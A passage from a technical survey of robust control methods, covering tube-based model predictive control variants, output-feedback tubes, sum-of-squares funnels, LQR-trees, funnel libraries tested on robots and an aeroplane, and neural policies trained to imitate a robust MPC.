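Recursive feasibility again follows from shifting the previous plan and correcting it for the disturbance that has just occurred. The input limit for a moment two steps ahead is 0.75, and it rises to 0.82 one step later, when that moment is only one step ahead. The difference of 0.07 is the most that the feedback can need at that moment to correct the new disturbance. The same holds for every other limit. The plan must end far enough inside a set that is robust positively invariant under the original limits.

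Zanon and Gros prove that every plan allowed by the rigid tube corresponds to one allowed by the growing tube, but not vice versa. In their simulation, which starts at (−0.34, 1.32), the growing tube's controller immediately applies the full input of −1. The rigid tube's controller can plan an input of at most 0.66 in magnitude, and it reaches the full input only if the error lies where the feedback adds the remaining 0.34. The growing tube therefore works from more starting states. The difference is modest, though, since the two schemes give the same inputs in most cases, and Zanon and Gros chose a horizon of only four steps because longer horizons make the difference harder to see in their plots.

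The original proof for the growing tube was also weaker, since it showed convergence but not stability. Later work proved stability, and Zanon and Gros add a Lyapunov function closely related to the one for the rigid scheme.

In *Tube MPC with Time-Varying Cross-Sections*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine the growing tube with a free initial state. They split the error into a known part, initially x − z0, and an unknown part from future disturbances. After k steps the known part is exactly Φ^k(x − z0), so only the unknown part needs to be bounded by a set, which starts as a single point. They prove robust exponential stability from the same starting states as the scheme of Chisci and colleagues.

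Their method also avoids constructing R. For each limit, the computer finds the largest value of a linear function over W at each step and adds it to a running total. If W is a box, that value is a sum of absolute values. This avoids much of the growth in the number of inequalities that makes R hard to compute in many dimensions, but the engineer still has to compute the terminal set explicitly.

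### Tubes that the controller reshapes online

In its most general form, a tube is a sequence of sets X0, X1, …, XN with a control law for each set. Each set must stay within the limits, and its control law must move every point in it into the next set whatever the disturbance. Searching over all such sequences is intractable, so each practical scheme fixes some part of the tube in advance. Langson and colleagues (2004) fixed comparatively little, solving online for the sets and a piecewise affine control law together with the plan. Raković and Mayne present their rigid tube as computationally simpler.

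*Homothetic* tubes keep the shape of R and let the controller choose its size at each step. In the scalar system, the half-widths r only have to satisfy r+ ≥ 0.5r + 0.1. Both a constant 0.2 and the growing sequence 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 meet this condition. *Elastic* tubes also let each face of the set move separately. The 2025 paper on zonotope-based elastic tubes, cited earlier for its set operations, is an example of this approach.

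The flexibility is most useful when the disturbance depends on the plan. If the factor 1.2 in the scalar system is uncertain by ±0.05, the model error can be as large as 0.05|x|. A rigid tube must be sized for the worst case, |x| = 1, everywhere, which raises the disturbance bound to 0.15 and the half-width to 0.3. An adjustable tube needs a half-width of only (0.1 + 0.05|z|)/0.45 around a plan that stays at z. That half-width is 0.3 when |z| is at its new limit of 0.7, but 0.22 near the origin.

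Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Model Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* that some homothetic schemes add the tube's centres as decision variables, which increases computation when the horizon is long or there are many state variables. A fixed shape also overestimates the set of states the system can reach. Letting the tube's faces move independently enlarges the set of workable starting states but adds still more variables. Their method keeps the predicted states and inputs inside a container of fixed shape and adjustable size. The model error then lies in a precomputed set scaled by the same factor, and the dynamics can determine the tube's shape. They report a larger set of starting states than a homothetic tube gives, with fewer variables and constraints.

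All of these schemes fix the feedback beforehand, whereas *system-level* tubes optimise it online along with the plan. Optimising a gain for each step directly would make the problem non-convex, because the error after several steps contains products such as (A + BK2)(A + BK1). System-level tubes instead optimise the input's response to each past disturbance. States and inputs are then linear in the unknowns, so the problem stays convex. Raković and Mayne use the same method to design R, but only once, in advance.

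For a system with two state variables, one input and a horizon of 21 steps, the additional unknowns are:

| Tube | Chosen online besides the 21 inputs | Extra numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | Nothing | 0 |
| Rigid | Initial nominal state | 2 |
| Homothetic | Initial nominal state and one size per step | 24 |
| Elastic | Initial nominal state and one offset per face per step | 2 + 22 per face |
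| System-level | Response to each past disturbance | 420 |

The last figure grows with the square of the horizon, and doubling the horizon to 42 steps would raise it to 1,722. The figure is also a minimum, since the solver needs more variables to express the worst case over W.

### Nonlinear systems

The guarantees of Mayne, Seron and Raković depend on linearity, because the drift of a nonlinear system depends on where the plan is.

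A common substitute is *incremental stabilizability*, the existence of a feedback that makes any two nearby trajectories approach each other at a known rate. In the usual formulation, a function D(x, z) measures the gap between the real and nominal states, and the feedback reduces it to at most ρD(x, z) after one step, with ρ < 1. If a disturbance can add at most b to the gap, then a tube of size s around the plan grows to at most

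s+ = ρs + b,

and never exceeds b/(1 − ρ) if it starts below that value. The controller tightens each limit by a constant times s. The tube thus adds one number per step, however many state variables the system has.

For example, add a nonlinear term to the scalar system:

x+ = 1.2x + 0.1 sin x + u + w.

With u = v − 0.7(x − z), the error obeys e+ = 0.5e + 0.1(sin x − sin z) + w. Since |sin x − sin z| ≤ |x − z| = |e|, it follows that |e+| ≤ 0.6|e| + 0.1. The tube's half-width is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.2 for any nominal state z, and the nominal limits are 0.75 for the state and 0.825 for the input.

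The bound is slightly loose because the single factor 0.6 has to cover the states where the error contracts most slowly. Away from zero the sine is less steep, so the error contracts faster. For a system with many state variables, finding any function D is usually the hardest part of the design, and the condition may hold only while the gap is small. The online problem is also no longer a quadratic programme, so a solver may return a plan that isn't the best one. The limits still hold, because the shifted-plan argument needs only a feasible plan.

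Schwenkel and colleagues (2021) use a similar scalar recursion for linear systems with delays or unmodelled dynamics. The controller predicts the recursion along with the plan and uses its value to scale the tube. The tube widens only when the planned motion excites the uncertain part of the system.

### Noisy and incomplete measurements

So far we have assumed exact measurements of x. An observation error ν adds BKν to the disturbance. If |ν| ≤ 0.1, this widens the scalar tube from 0.2 to 0.34.

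The input limit shrinks for two reasons. The feedback responds to a larger error and also to the noise itself, so the correction can reach 0.7 × (0.34 + 0.1) = 0.31. An action error has to fit within the input limit in the same way:

| Errors present | Half-width of tube | Limit on z | Limit on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance up to 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The same, and observation error up to 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
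| The same disturbance, and action error up to 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These tubes hold if the plan continues from its own last nominal state. Choosing z0 freely is a problem because the controller can't check whether x − z0 lies in R without knowing x, and it often has to infer some state variables rather than measure them.

Mayne and colleagues (2006), in *Robust output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems*, solve both problems with an observer and two sets. The measurement is y = Cx + ν, and a *Luenberger observer* updates an estimate x̂ with the model and a correction for the mismatch:

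x̂+ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

The controller applies u = v + K(x̂ − z). The drift again splits into the estimation error ε = x − x̂ and the control error c = x̂ − z, which obey

ε+ = (A − LC)ε + w − Lν,
c+ = (A + BK)c + L(Cε + ν).

The first equation doesn't contain c. The engineer can therefore choose L to make A − LC stable and compute an RPI set E for the estimation error. The second equation then has a disturbance L(Cε + ν) with a known bound, and an RPI set T for the control error follows. The plan has to satisfy

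z ∈ X ⊖ (E ⊕ T) and v ∈ U ⊖ KT.

Online, the condition x − z0 ∈ R becomes x̂ − z0 ∈ T, which the controller can check. The shifted-plan proof carries over if the estimation error starts in E. The controller can't verify that from a single measurement, so the engineer has to assume a bound on the initial error.

Computing the sets one after the other gives a loose bound on the drift. In the scalar system with measurement y = x + ν and observer gain L = 1.2, the estimation error equals w − 1.2ν from the previous step, so its magnitude is at most 0.22. The control error obeys c+ = 0.5c + 1.2(ε + ν), so its bound is 1.2 × 0.32/0.5 = 0.77. Together they allow a drift of 0.99, which leaves the plan about 0.01 of the limit of 1. The best choice of observer gain only lowers the total to 0.94. However, the actual drift under L = 1.2 never exceeds 0.51. A noise value ν changes the estimation error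 by −1.2ν and the control error by +1.2ν at the same step, so the two changes cancel in the real state, but separate sets count both at full size.

Treating ε and c as one system with twice as many state variables removes this double counting. Lorenzetti and Pavone, in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, compute a single RPI set for the pair. On the test system of the 2006 paper, the two-set scheme tightened the limits on the two states by 33% and 82% more than the single-set scheme did, and the limit on the input by 59% more. Over 1,000 random starting points, simulated without disturbances, the objective being minimized was 41% higher on average with the two-set scheme. However, the two-set scheme worked from some starting states closer to the upper state limits. Lorenzetti and Pavone attribute this to its free choice of z0, which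 their simpler scheme lacks. They also applied the single set to a wind turbine model with ten state variables. *RLO-MPC* (2021) combines the two errors in the same way for machines that repeat a task.

Other work changes the observer. *Robust output feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* uses interval observers, which carry guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the state, and reports a larger set of workable starting states while requiring little computation. In *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints*, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2025) design the controller and the observer to minimise the tightening, for systems whose uncertainty may be nonlinear and have its own dynamics. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) drops the assumption that A and B are known, so the estimation error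 also depends on the errors in the estimated matrices, multiplied by the current state and input. As the controller refines its estimates during operation, the set that bounds the estimation error never grows.

### Is the tube too cautious?

The usual objection to tube MPC is that it leaves room for disturbances that hardly ever occur. If the disturbance in the scalar system is independent from step to step and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.067. The tube's half-width of 0.2 is three times that, and the plan has to leave this margin at every step.

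The objection is strong when disturbances are independent. Stochastic MPC then tightens the limits less and accepts a stated probability of violating them. But many disturbances persist. A steady wind or a wrong mass in the model pushes the system in the same direction at every step, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 drives the scalar error towards its worst-case value of 0.2. Where such disturbances are possible, the worst case can occur in ordinary operation.

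For a given W and K, a growing tube tightens the limits no more than necessary. For each limit and each step ahead, some sequence of disturbances from W would bring the real system to the original limit if the plan were at the tightened one, so any less tightening would allow a violation. Avoidable caution therefore comes from a W that is larger than the real disturbances, a feedback fixed in advance, a rigid tube used where it could grow, or sets that overestimate the error. Estimating W from data addresses the first, and the tube variants above address the others, with the computational demands described. The terminal set can also exclude starting states when the horizon is short. Balandat, in *Interpolation in Output-Feedback Tube-Based Robust MPC*, enlarges the set of workable starting states by interpolating between terminal controllers, with a modest increase in complexity.

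Tube MPC also minimises the objective for the nominal plan, not its expected or worst-case value for the real trajectory. It guarantees that the system stays within its limits, but another controller may perform better within them. Min-max MPC optimises the worst case directly, but Zanon and Gros consider it arguably difficult to solve.

A rigid tube with a fixed gain can sometimes recover from the same set of states as the best possible controller. The scalar system is an example if we drop its state limit and keep |u| ≤ 1. From x = 4.5, even the full input of −1 gives 5.4 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5 under the worst disturbance, so no controller can guarantee recovery from 4.5 or beyond. The tube controller plans with inputs of at most 0.86 in magnitude, so its nominal state can recover from anything below 0.86/0.2 = 4.3. The real state may be 0.2 further out, so with a long enough horizon the tube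 controller also recovers from every state below 4.5. In several dimensions, a fixed gain generally fails to recover from some states that the best controller can handle, and covering those states is the main reason to use a system-level tube.

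## Funnels and LQR-trees

A funnel is computed for a single trajectory, whereas a nonlinear tube uses one contraction rate for every plan. The engineer first chooses the manoeuvre and then computes a set around it, which can widen during a sharp turn and narrow again when the robot flies straight. Most work on funnels comes from robotics and treats time as continuous, with ė denoting the rate at which the error changes.

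### The condition on the boundary

Let z(t) and v(t) be the nominal trajectory from time 0 to T, and suppose that under feedback the error e = x − z obeys ė = g(e, t). A funnel is the set of errors with

V(e, t) ≤ ρ(t),

where V is zero at e = 0 and positive elsewhere, and ρ is a positive level that can change over time. Engineers usually choose a quadratic V = eᵀP(t)e, which makes the cross-section of the funnel an ellipsoid at every moment. The cross-section at time 0 is the *inlet* and the one at time T is the *outlet*.

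The system stays inside if V grows no faster than ρ on the boundary:

wherever V(e, t) = ρ(t), V̇ ≤ ρ̇.

Here V̇ = ∂V/∂t + ∇V · g(e, t) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The system can leave the funnel only if, at some moment, V − ρ is zero and about to become positive. If V̇ < ρ̇ on the boundary, V − ρ is falling at any such moment, so the system can't leave. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Jaffar, 2026) proves the version that allows equality, using Nagumo's theorem on invariant sets. The proof requires Lipschitz dynamics, bounded cross-sections and a gradient of V that is never zero on the boundary. An ellipsoid centred on the plan meets the last two requirements.

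Unlike a Lyapunov function, V may rise inside a funnel, and even on its boundary if ρ rises at least as fast. A feedback loop that amplifies errors for half a second can therefore still have a funnel, but the funnel widens during that time.

In the error equation ė = −e + e³, the feedback term −e pulls small errors back, but beyond |e| = 1 the cubic term is stronger and the error grows. With V = e², V̇ = 2eė = −2e² + 2e⁴, which equals −2ρ + 2ρ² on the funnel boundary V = ρ. If ρ is constant, the condition V̇ ≤ ρ̇ on the boundary becomes −2ρ + 2ρ² ≤ 0, which holds up to ρ = 1.

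### Checking the condition with sums of squares

In one dimension the boundary consists of two points. For a robot with twelve state variables it is the surface of a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid, and no simulation can test every point on it. *Sum-of-squares* (SOS) programming replaces the test with algebra. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. The engineer therefore looks for a polynomial λ(e), called a *multiplier*, that makes

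ρ̇ − V̇ − λ(ρ − V)

a sum of squares. On the boundary ρ − V is zero, so the term with λ vanishes and ρ̇ − V̇ can't be negative. Away from the boundary, λ may take any value, positive or negative.

In the example, setting ρ = 0.81 and λ = 2e² turns the expression into 2e² − 2e⁴ − 2e²(0.81 − e²) = 0.38e², which is a square. This proves that an error starting at 0.9 or less never exceeds 0.9.

For larger systems, a computer searches for λ. The vector m contains all products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀGm for some symmetric matrix G with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of G and the coefficients of λ. Finding a λ and such a G that satisfy these equations is a *semidefinite programme*, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

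A funnel can be valid even if the search fails. Some nonnegative polynomials, such as Motzkin's a⁴b² + a²b⁴ − 3a²b² + 1, aren't sums of squares. The engineer also fixes the degree of λ in advance, and a higher degree might have worked. Engineers accept this limitation because deciding exactly whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard for degree four and above.

The method requires ė to be a polynomial in e. Robot dynamics contain sines and cosines, so engineers usually replace the dynamics with a third-degree Taylor expansion around the nominal trajectory. The feedback must also be a polynomial because it is part of the closed loop. The usual choice is *time-varying LQR*, which linearises the dynamics along the trajectory and computes a gain K(t) for each moment, giving u = v + K(t)e. This feedback meets the requirement because it is linear in the error, but a typical neural network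 does not.

### Searching for V, ρ and λ in turn

The expression to check contains the products λρ and λV, so if λ, ρ and V are all unknown, the problem is no longer a semidefinite programme. The standard solution is to alternate, holding V and ρ fixed while searching for λ, then holding λ fixed while improving V and ρ.

In the example, let λ = be² and search for the largest constant ρ. The expression equals (2 − bρ)e² + (b − 2)e⁴, so it is a sum of squares if b is at least 2 and bρ is at most 2. Starting from ρ = 0.5 and always taking the b in the middle of the allowed range gives:

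| Current ρ | Allowed b | Chosen b | Largest ρ for this b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 2 to 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.89 | 2 to 2.25 | 2.125 | 0.94 |

The level never gets worse, because the previous solution remains available, but it may not reach the best value. If the solver had chosen b = 4 in the first round, the largest ρ would have been 0.5 again and the search would have stalled. In *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Tobenkin, Manchester and Tedrake (2010) use the multiplier step to search for the λ that satisfies the condition with the largest margin.

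The search also needs a valid starting point. For V, a candidate is the time-varying LQR cost-to-go eᵀS(t)e, where S comes from integrating the Riccati equation backwards from the end of the trajectory. For ρ, the usual guess is an exponential in time. On a unicycle model, Jaffar tried 16 guesses that differed in their final level and in how fast the level changed. Seven violated the required inlet or outlet, which a simple calculation can show before optimisation. Four more were too wide at the inlet for the solver to find multipliers. The other five led to funnels whose volumes differed by only 4.6%, so the choice of guess mainly affected whether the method worked.

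### The LQR-trees algorithm

A funnel covers only the states near one trajectory. Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues introduced LQR-trees in 2010 to cover a whole region with funnels that all lead to the same goal. Natarajan, Rajasekaran and Taylor (2017), in *Towards Planning and Control of Hybrid Systems with Limit Cycle*, describe the algorithm and extend it to walking. It starts with an LQR controller that holds the system at the goal, and with a set of states from which SOS programming proves that this controller succeeds. This set is the root of the tree. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

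1. It draws a random state from the region of interest. If an existing funnel already contains that state, it draws another.
2. It finds the nearest point of the tree, using the LQR cost as the measure of distance. A state may be close in ordinary distance but expensive to reach, for example when a pendulum is moving in the wrong direction.
3. It computes a trajectory from the sampled state to the tree with *direct collocation*, which optimises the states and inputs at a series of time points together. If the optimiser finds no trajectory, the algorithm returns to step 1.
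4. It computes a time-varying LQR controller along the new trajectory.
5. It searches for the largest ρ(t) that satisfies the boundary condition and keeps the outlet inside the part of the tree that the trajectory joins.
6. It adds the trajectory, its controller and its funnel to the tree.

In operation, the controller finds a funnel that contains the current state and applies that funnel's feedback until the funnel's trajectory ends. The state is then inside the next funnel, so the controller switches to that funnel's feedback, and continues this way until the state reaches the goal. The controller does not have to compute any trajectory online.

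The coverage claim is probabilistic. As the number of branches grows, the funnels should together cover every state in the bounded region from which the goal is reachable. Tobenkin and colleagues support this by proving that, for any trajectory ending inside the goal region, an LQR-like ellipsoid that shrinks exponentially towards the start is a valid funnel if it shrinks fast enough. Every successful branch therefore adds some volume. But the volume may be tiny, and the result doesn't help with states that the trajectory optimiser fails to connect, so it gives no bound on how many branches a tree needs.

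The original test used a pendulum, which has only two state variables, angle and angular velocity. More variables make coverage much harder. A funnel half as wide as the region in every direction covers at most a quarter of the region in two dimensions, but at most 1/4,096 of it in twelve dimensions.

Reist and colleagues replaced the SOS step with simulation and tested the method on a cart-pole, a pendulum on a moving cart. *Robust Co-Design of Canonical Underactuated Systems for Increased Certifiable Stability* (Girlanda, Shala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the simulations shrink the funnel. The funnel starts too large, and whenever a simulated run from inside it misses the goal, the algorithm lowers ρ at each later time to the value of V on that run. Simulation is easier to program than SOS but needs a huge number of samples, and the resulting funnel is an estimate without a proof.

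### Reaching a goal and bounding the drift

The funnels in an LQR-tree identify which states reach the goal, whereas the drift bound in a tube describes where the system can go from a given set of starting states. Both are called funnels and use the same boundary condition. Majumdar and Tedrake (2017) explain the difference in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*.

A *goal-reaching funnel* has a fixed outlet, and the engineer makes the rest as large as possible. Every state inside reaches the goal, but states outside may too. A *bounding funnel* has to contain a given set of starting states, and the engineer makes it as small as possible. It contains every state the system can reach from that set, and usually some it can't. A planner avoiding obstacles needs the bounding kind, because a larger funnel collides with more obstacles.

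The original LQR-trees also assume that no disturbance acts on the system. Majumdar and Tedrake include disturbances by requiring the boundary condition for every w in W. They describe W by polynomial inequalities and add multipliers for these. If W is the set where h(w) ≥ 0, the SOS expression becomes

ρ̇ − V̇ − λ(ρ − V) − σh(w),

where σ is itself a sum of squares. On the boundary and for any w in W, this again gives ρ̇ − V̇ ≥ 0.

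The scalar example shows how much this matters. Let ė = −e + e³ + w, and compare the largest funnel that ends within 0.5 after two seconds when w = 0 with the smallest one that starts from 0.5 when |w| ≤ 0.1:

| Time (s) | Half-width, goal-reaching, no disturbance | Half-width, bounding, disturbance up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

At e = 0.97 the feedback reduces the error at a rate of only 0.05, so a steady disturbance of 0.1 makes the error grow without limit. The goal-reaching funnel is correct for the undisturbed system, but near its edge it does not guard against even a small disturbance. Including the disturbance in the condition fixes this, and the funnel then never gets wider than 0.946, however early it starts.

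The choice also affects the optimisation, because minimising an ellipsoid's volume is a convex problem once the multipliers are fixed, but maximising it is not. Work on goal-reaching funnels therefore maximises a substitute, such as the sum of the levels ρ.

### Chaining funnels and choosing them in flight

Two funnels can run in sequence if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second. This is *sequential composition*, and a chain of such funnels is itself a funnel. For quadratic V, testing this condition means checking whether one ellipsoid contains another. The bounding funnel in the table can follow itself indefinitely because its outlet of 0.17 fits inside its inlet of 0.5.

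Jaffar avoids checking pairs of funnels. Each funnel has to contain a standard inlet set and end inside a smaller standard outlet set, so any two funnels whose nominal trajectories meet can follow one another. The unicycle funnel's inlet had 2,205 times the volume of its outlet, while the standard sets required a ratio of only 2.47. This margin depends on the model having no disturbances, because the outlet can't shrink below the drift that disturbances cause.

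Many robots allow a weaker condition. A drone's dynamics don't depend on its position, so the planner can shift a funnel computed at one place to any other. Suppose a funnel ends with a position error of up to 0.3 metres and the next one accepts only 0.1. No shift chosen in advance works for every possible end position. But once the drone has arrived and measured its position, the planner can centre the next funnel there. For this *runtime composition*, only the remaining variables, such as speed and tilt, have to fit inside the next funnel.

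Majumdar and Tedrake build *funnel libraries* on this idea. They compute a set of manoeuvres and their bounding funnels offline. In flight, the planner searches the funnels that can follow the current one for a funnel it can shift so that the inlet contains the current state and the whole funnel avoids obstacles. If it finds none, it falls back on a failsafe manoeuvre such as stopping or hovering. It searches again when a manoeuvre is nearly or fully complete, when a new obstacle appears in the funnel, or when the state leaves the funnel because a disturbance was larger than the model allowed.

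They compared this with a planner that picked the trajectory with the most clearance from obstacles. Both drove a simulated ground vehicle through 100 random obstacle fields at speeds that varied between 9 and 11 metres per second. With the funnel library, the vehicle tended to get much further before its first collision. In one case the clearance planner would have swerved around two obstacles because that path stayed further from them. But speed errors matter more in a turn, so the funnel for the swerve was wide, and only the narrow funnel between the obstacles was certain to avoid a collision.

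For a simulated quadrotor, they also derived conditions on the obstacles, such as minimum gaps and maximum widths, under which the planner always finds a safe funnel. The quadrotor can then fly forever without a collision, provided the model is right and its sensors have enough range.

### Tests on real machines

Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake (2012), in *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming*, ran what they believed was the first hardware test of SOS funnels. They used an Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the elbow, which has to swing up and balance. Its drive slips if the torque exceeds 5 newton metres. They computed a goal-reaching funnel that accounted for this limit and optimised the feedback along with it. The funnel's inlet strictly contained the inlet obtained with time-varying LQR. The search took 39 rounds, or about 77 minutes.

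Majumdar and colleagues started the robot 30 times from random states inside the funnel, and it swung up and balanced every time. But some runs left the funnel towards the end of the swing. None did in 100 simulations, so they attribute the violations to errors in the model and in the estimated joint speeds. The funnel was also very narrow in some directions near the end, so a small deviation was enough to leave it. The robot still succeeded because some states outside the funnel also lead to the goal. The success rate therefore doesn't validate the certificate, which failed in some of these runs.

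The aeroplane experiments in *Funnel Libraries* tested the certificate more directly. The aeroplane weighed 76.6 grams, had a wingspan of 0.44 metres and flew at about 12 miles per hour in a room with motion-capture cameras. Majumdar and Tedrake launched it about 50 times to measure the spread of starting states and fitted an ellipsoid around them. They then computed a left-turn funnel that contained this ellipsoid. The computation took about an hour for the twelve-state model.

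The aeroplane stayed inside the funnel in all 30 flights. This is good evidence for the model, although the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10% (at 95% confidence). The funnel was computed without accounting for disturbances or limits on the control surfaces. It stayed valid because the room was calm and the feedback rarely reached those limits.

Majumdar and Tedrake then built a library of 40 manoeuvres and flew the aeroplane through 15 obstacle courses, most of them once. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch and chose one funnel for the whole flight, without replanning. The aeroplane cleared 14 courses, including one that it cleared again in five repeat flights. On the remaining course it clipped a pole near the end of an aggressive manoeuvre, because the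 feedback controller commanded more than the control surfaces could deliver. Majumdar and Tedrake had left that limit out of the funnel computation to save time. In a few other flights, a bad launch put the aeroplane outside most funnel inlets and triggered the failsafe, and they repeated those flights.

### How the computation grows

The size of the matrix G determines most of the cost. With n state variables and a polynomial of degree 2d, G has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. Jaffar measured the time for one round of the alternation on a laptop-class processor, with 40 time points for the unicycle and 25 for the other systems:

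| System | State variables | Degree of λ | Rows of G | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 6 | 35 | 31 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 | 15 | 7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 6 | 70 | 66 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 2 | 91 | 4.6 min |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 455 | did not finish |

Raising the degree of λ from 2 to 6 took four to nine times as long and made the funnels only 4% to 9% smaller, so the low degree is usually the better choice. For the quadrotor, even degree 4 was computationally infeasible because the problem is 24 times as large. At degree 2, four rounds would take about 18 minutes, similar to the 20 to 25 minutes per funnel that Majumdar and Tedrake report for their quadrotor.

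Most of this time goes into setting up the semidefinite programme; the solver took only 43 seconds of the quadrotor's 4.6 minutes. Since the programme's structure stays the same from round to round, better software could set it up once. This would help less on larger systems, where the solver takes a larger share of the time. From unicycle to quadrotor, the solver's time per time point grew 650-fold and the total time only 57-fold.

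Restricting G to *diagonally dominant* matrices, which have large diagonal entries compared with the rest of each row, reduces computation by turning the semidefinite programme into a linear programme. This scales much better but rejects some funnels that the full method can verify.

### What the certificates leave unproved

The proof covers only the polynomial model of the robot. The third-degree Taylor expansion of sin e is e − e³/6, which is off by 0.0003 at e = 0.5 but by 0.06 at e = 1.5. The error is largest at the edge of the funnel, where the boundary condition applies.

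Jaffar tested how much this matters for the unicycle. For each of three funnels of different sizes, Jaffar drew 1,000 random boundary points at each of 39 time points and checked the boundary condition with the true dynamics. None of the 39,000 points per funnel violated it, but the smallest margin was only 0.6% of the rate at which ρ changed. The test covered one system with three state variables, and sampling can miss a small region where the condition fails.

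A proof for the real dynamics would bound the expansion's error over the funnel and add it to the disturbance set. In the sine example, a disturbance of 0.0003 covers the error up to |e| = 0.5. The bound and the size of the funnel depend on each other, so the engineer has to assume a size and then confirm it. Alternatively, the engineer can replace sin θ and cos θ with variables s and c, subject to the constraint s² + c² = 1. This is exact but adds state variables, and the table above shows how much computation those require.

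Most methods for computing SOS funnels check the boundary condition only at selected times. Tobenkin and colleagues compared this sampling with an exact method that treats time as another polynomial variable. For a satellite model with six state variables, they split the trajectory into 48 intervals and checked 10 points in each. Two rounds took 11 minutes with sampling and 3.7 hours with the exact method, and the resulting funnels were almost identical.

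They also prove that for a fixed V and ρ, sufficiently fine sampling detects any clear violation. The result doesn't give the required sampling density, and it doesn't cover a search that adjusts V to pass at the chosen points. A practical check is to retest the finished funnel, held fixed, on a much finer grid. The exact method can be used when a full proof matters more than computing time. It doesn't need an exact nominal trajectory, because the condition concerns only the funnel's boundary.

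Ignoring input limits when computing a funnel can lead to a collision, as with the aeroplane that clipped the pole. Jaffar's funnels limit the planned input but not the feedback added to it. One remedy is to check the boundary condition separately for each combination of inputs at their upper limit, at their lower limit or in between. With m inputs, this gives 3^m conditions, or 81 for the aeroplane's four inputs. A second remedy is to require that the feedback never reaches a limit anywhere in the funnel. This adds only one condition per input but makes goal-reaching funnels smaller. The second remedy uses the same idea as constraint tightening in tube MPC.

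When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity jumps, but the funnel boundary condition assumes continuous motion. Natarajan and colleagues extend LQR-trees to a simple two-legged walker by setting the LQR cost matrix just before impact to AᵀSA, where A is the linearised effect of the impact on the error and S is the cost matrix just after. In simulation, the walker returned to its normal gait after disturbances to its position or velocity.

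The formula gives a candidate V on both sides of the impact, but the engineer still has to prove that the real, nonlinear impact maps one cross-section into the next. This is harder because states in the same cross-section hit the ground at different moments, so for a short time some have gone through the impact and others have not. The impact is also hard to model accurately, so the disturbance set may have to be large.

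### Funnels compared with tubes

Majumdar and Tedrake wrote in 2017 that tube MPC was generally limited to linear systems. Nonlinear tubes now exist, but their contraction rate has to hold across the whole operating range. An SOS funnel needs a Lyapunov function V for just one trajectory, and LQR provides a good first guess. This makes funnels easier to obtain than nonlinear tubes for manoeuvres such as the Acrobot's swing-up. Funnels lose this advantage for a linear system with convex constraints, because a single RPI set works for every plan.

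Funnels need little computation online. The feedback is a matrix multiplication, whereas tube MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. On a desktop computer, the ground vehicle's planner could check all 20 of its funnels about 50 times a second. The heavy computation is done offline and takes minutes to an hour for each new manoeuvre. If the robot's mass changes, the whole library may need recomputing.

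Tube MPC is more flexible when it replans, and recursive feasibility means that it always has a plan. A planner with a funnel library can only choose from the manoeuvres in the library, and if all of them lead to a collision, safety depends on the failsafe. LQR-trees are the least flexible of the three, because each tree is a lookup table for one goal, and an obstacle that appears later can block branches that were valid when the algorithm built them.

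Funnels have another advantage around obstacles, though. The free space around a pole isn't convex, so the quadratic programme in standard tube MPC can't represent it directly. With a funnel library, the planner only has to check whether a funnel of known shape hits the pole.

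## Learned policies that imitate a robust controller

Tube MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take longer than the step itself for a nonlinear system. Engineers can avoid this delay by solving the problem offline for many states and training a neural network to reproduce the solutions. This kind of learned policy is the easiest to analyse with a tube argument, because the MPC it imitates serves as the reference controller and already has a proof that covers bounded disturbances.

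Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, built a guarantee on this. It rests on four premises:

1. At every state the system visits, the network's action differs from the MPC's by at most η.
2. The model is exact, or its errors fit into the same margin.
3. The system is incrementally stabilizable.
4. The engineer designed the MPC to tolerate input errors of up to η.

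The network's action then equals the MPC's action plus a tolerable error. The system therefore stays within its limits and converges to an RPI set around the target, as it would under the MPC with a small actuator error. The size of that set depends on η. If the set fits inside the terminal set, switching to the terminal controller there brings the system to the target itself.

The guarantee follows from two premises, so an engineer can trust it only as far as there is good reason to believe both. The first is that the MPC tolerates input errors up to some bound, which depends on how the MPC is designed. The second is that the network's error stays within that bound at every visited state, which is much harder to establish.

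### How the MPC makes room for action errors

An action error of at most η moves the next state by at most λη, where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the input. The engineer then has to bound how this displacement develops over the planning horizon. Incremental stabilizability supplies the bound. Here the feedback shrinks a squared measure of the gap between trajectories by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, so the gap itself shrinks by √ρ. Hertneck and colleagues reduce the limits k steps ahead by the fraction

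ε_k = ε (1 − √ρ^k)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε is proportional to λη and measures the effect of one action error as a fraction of the limits.

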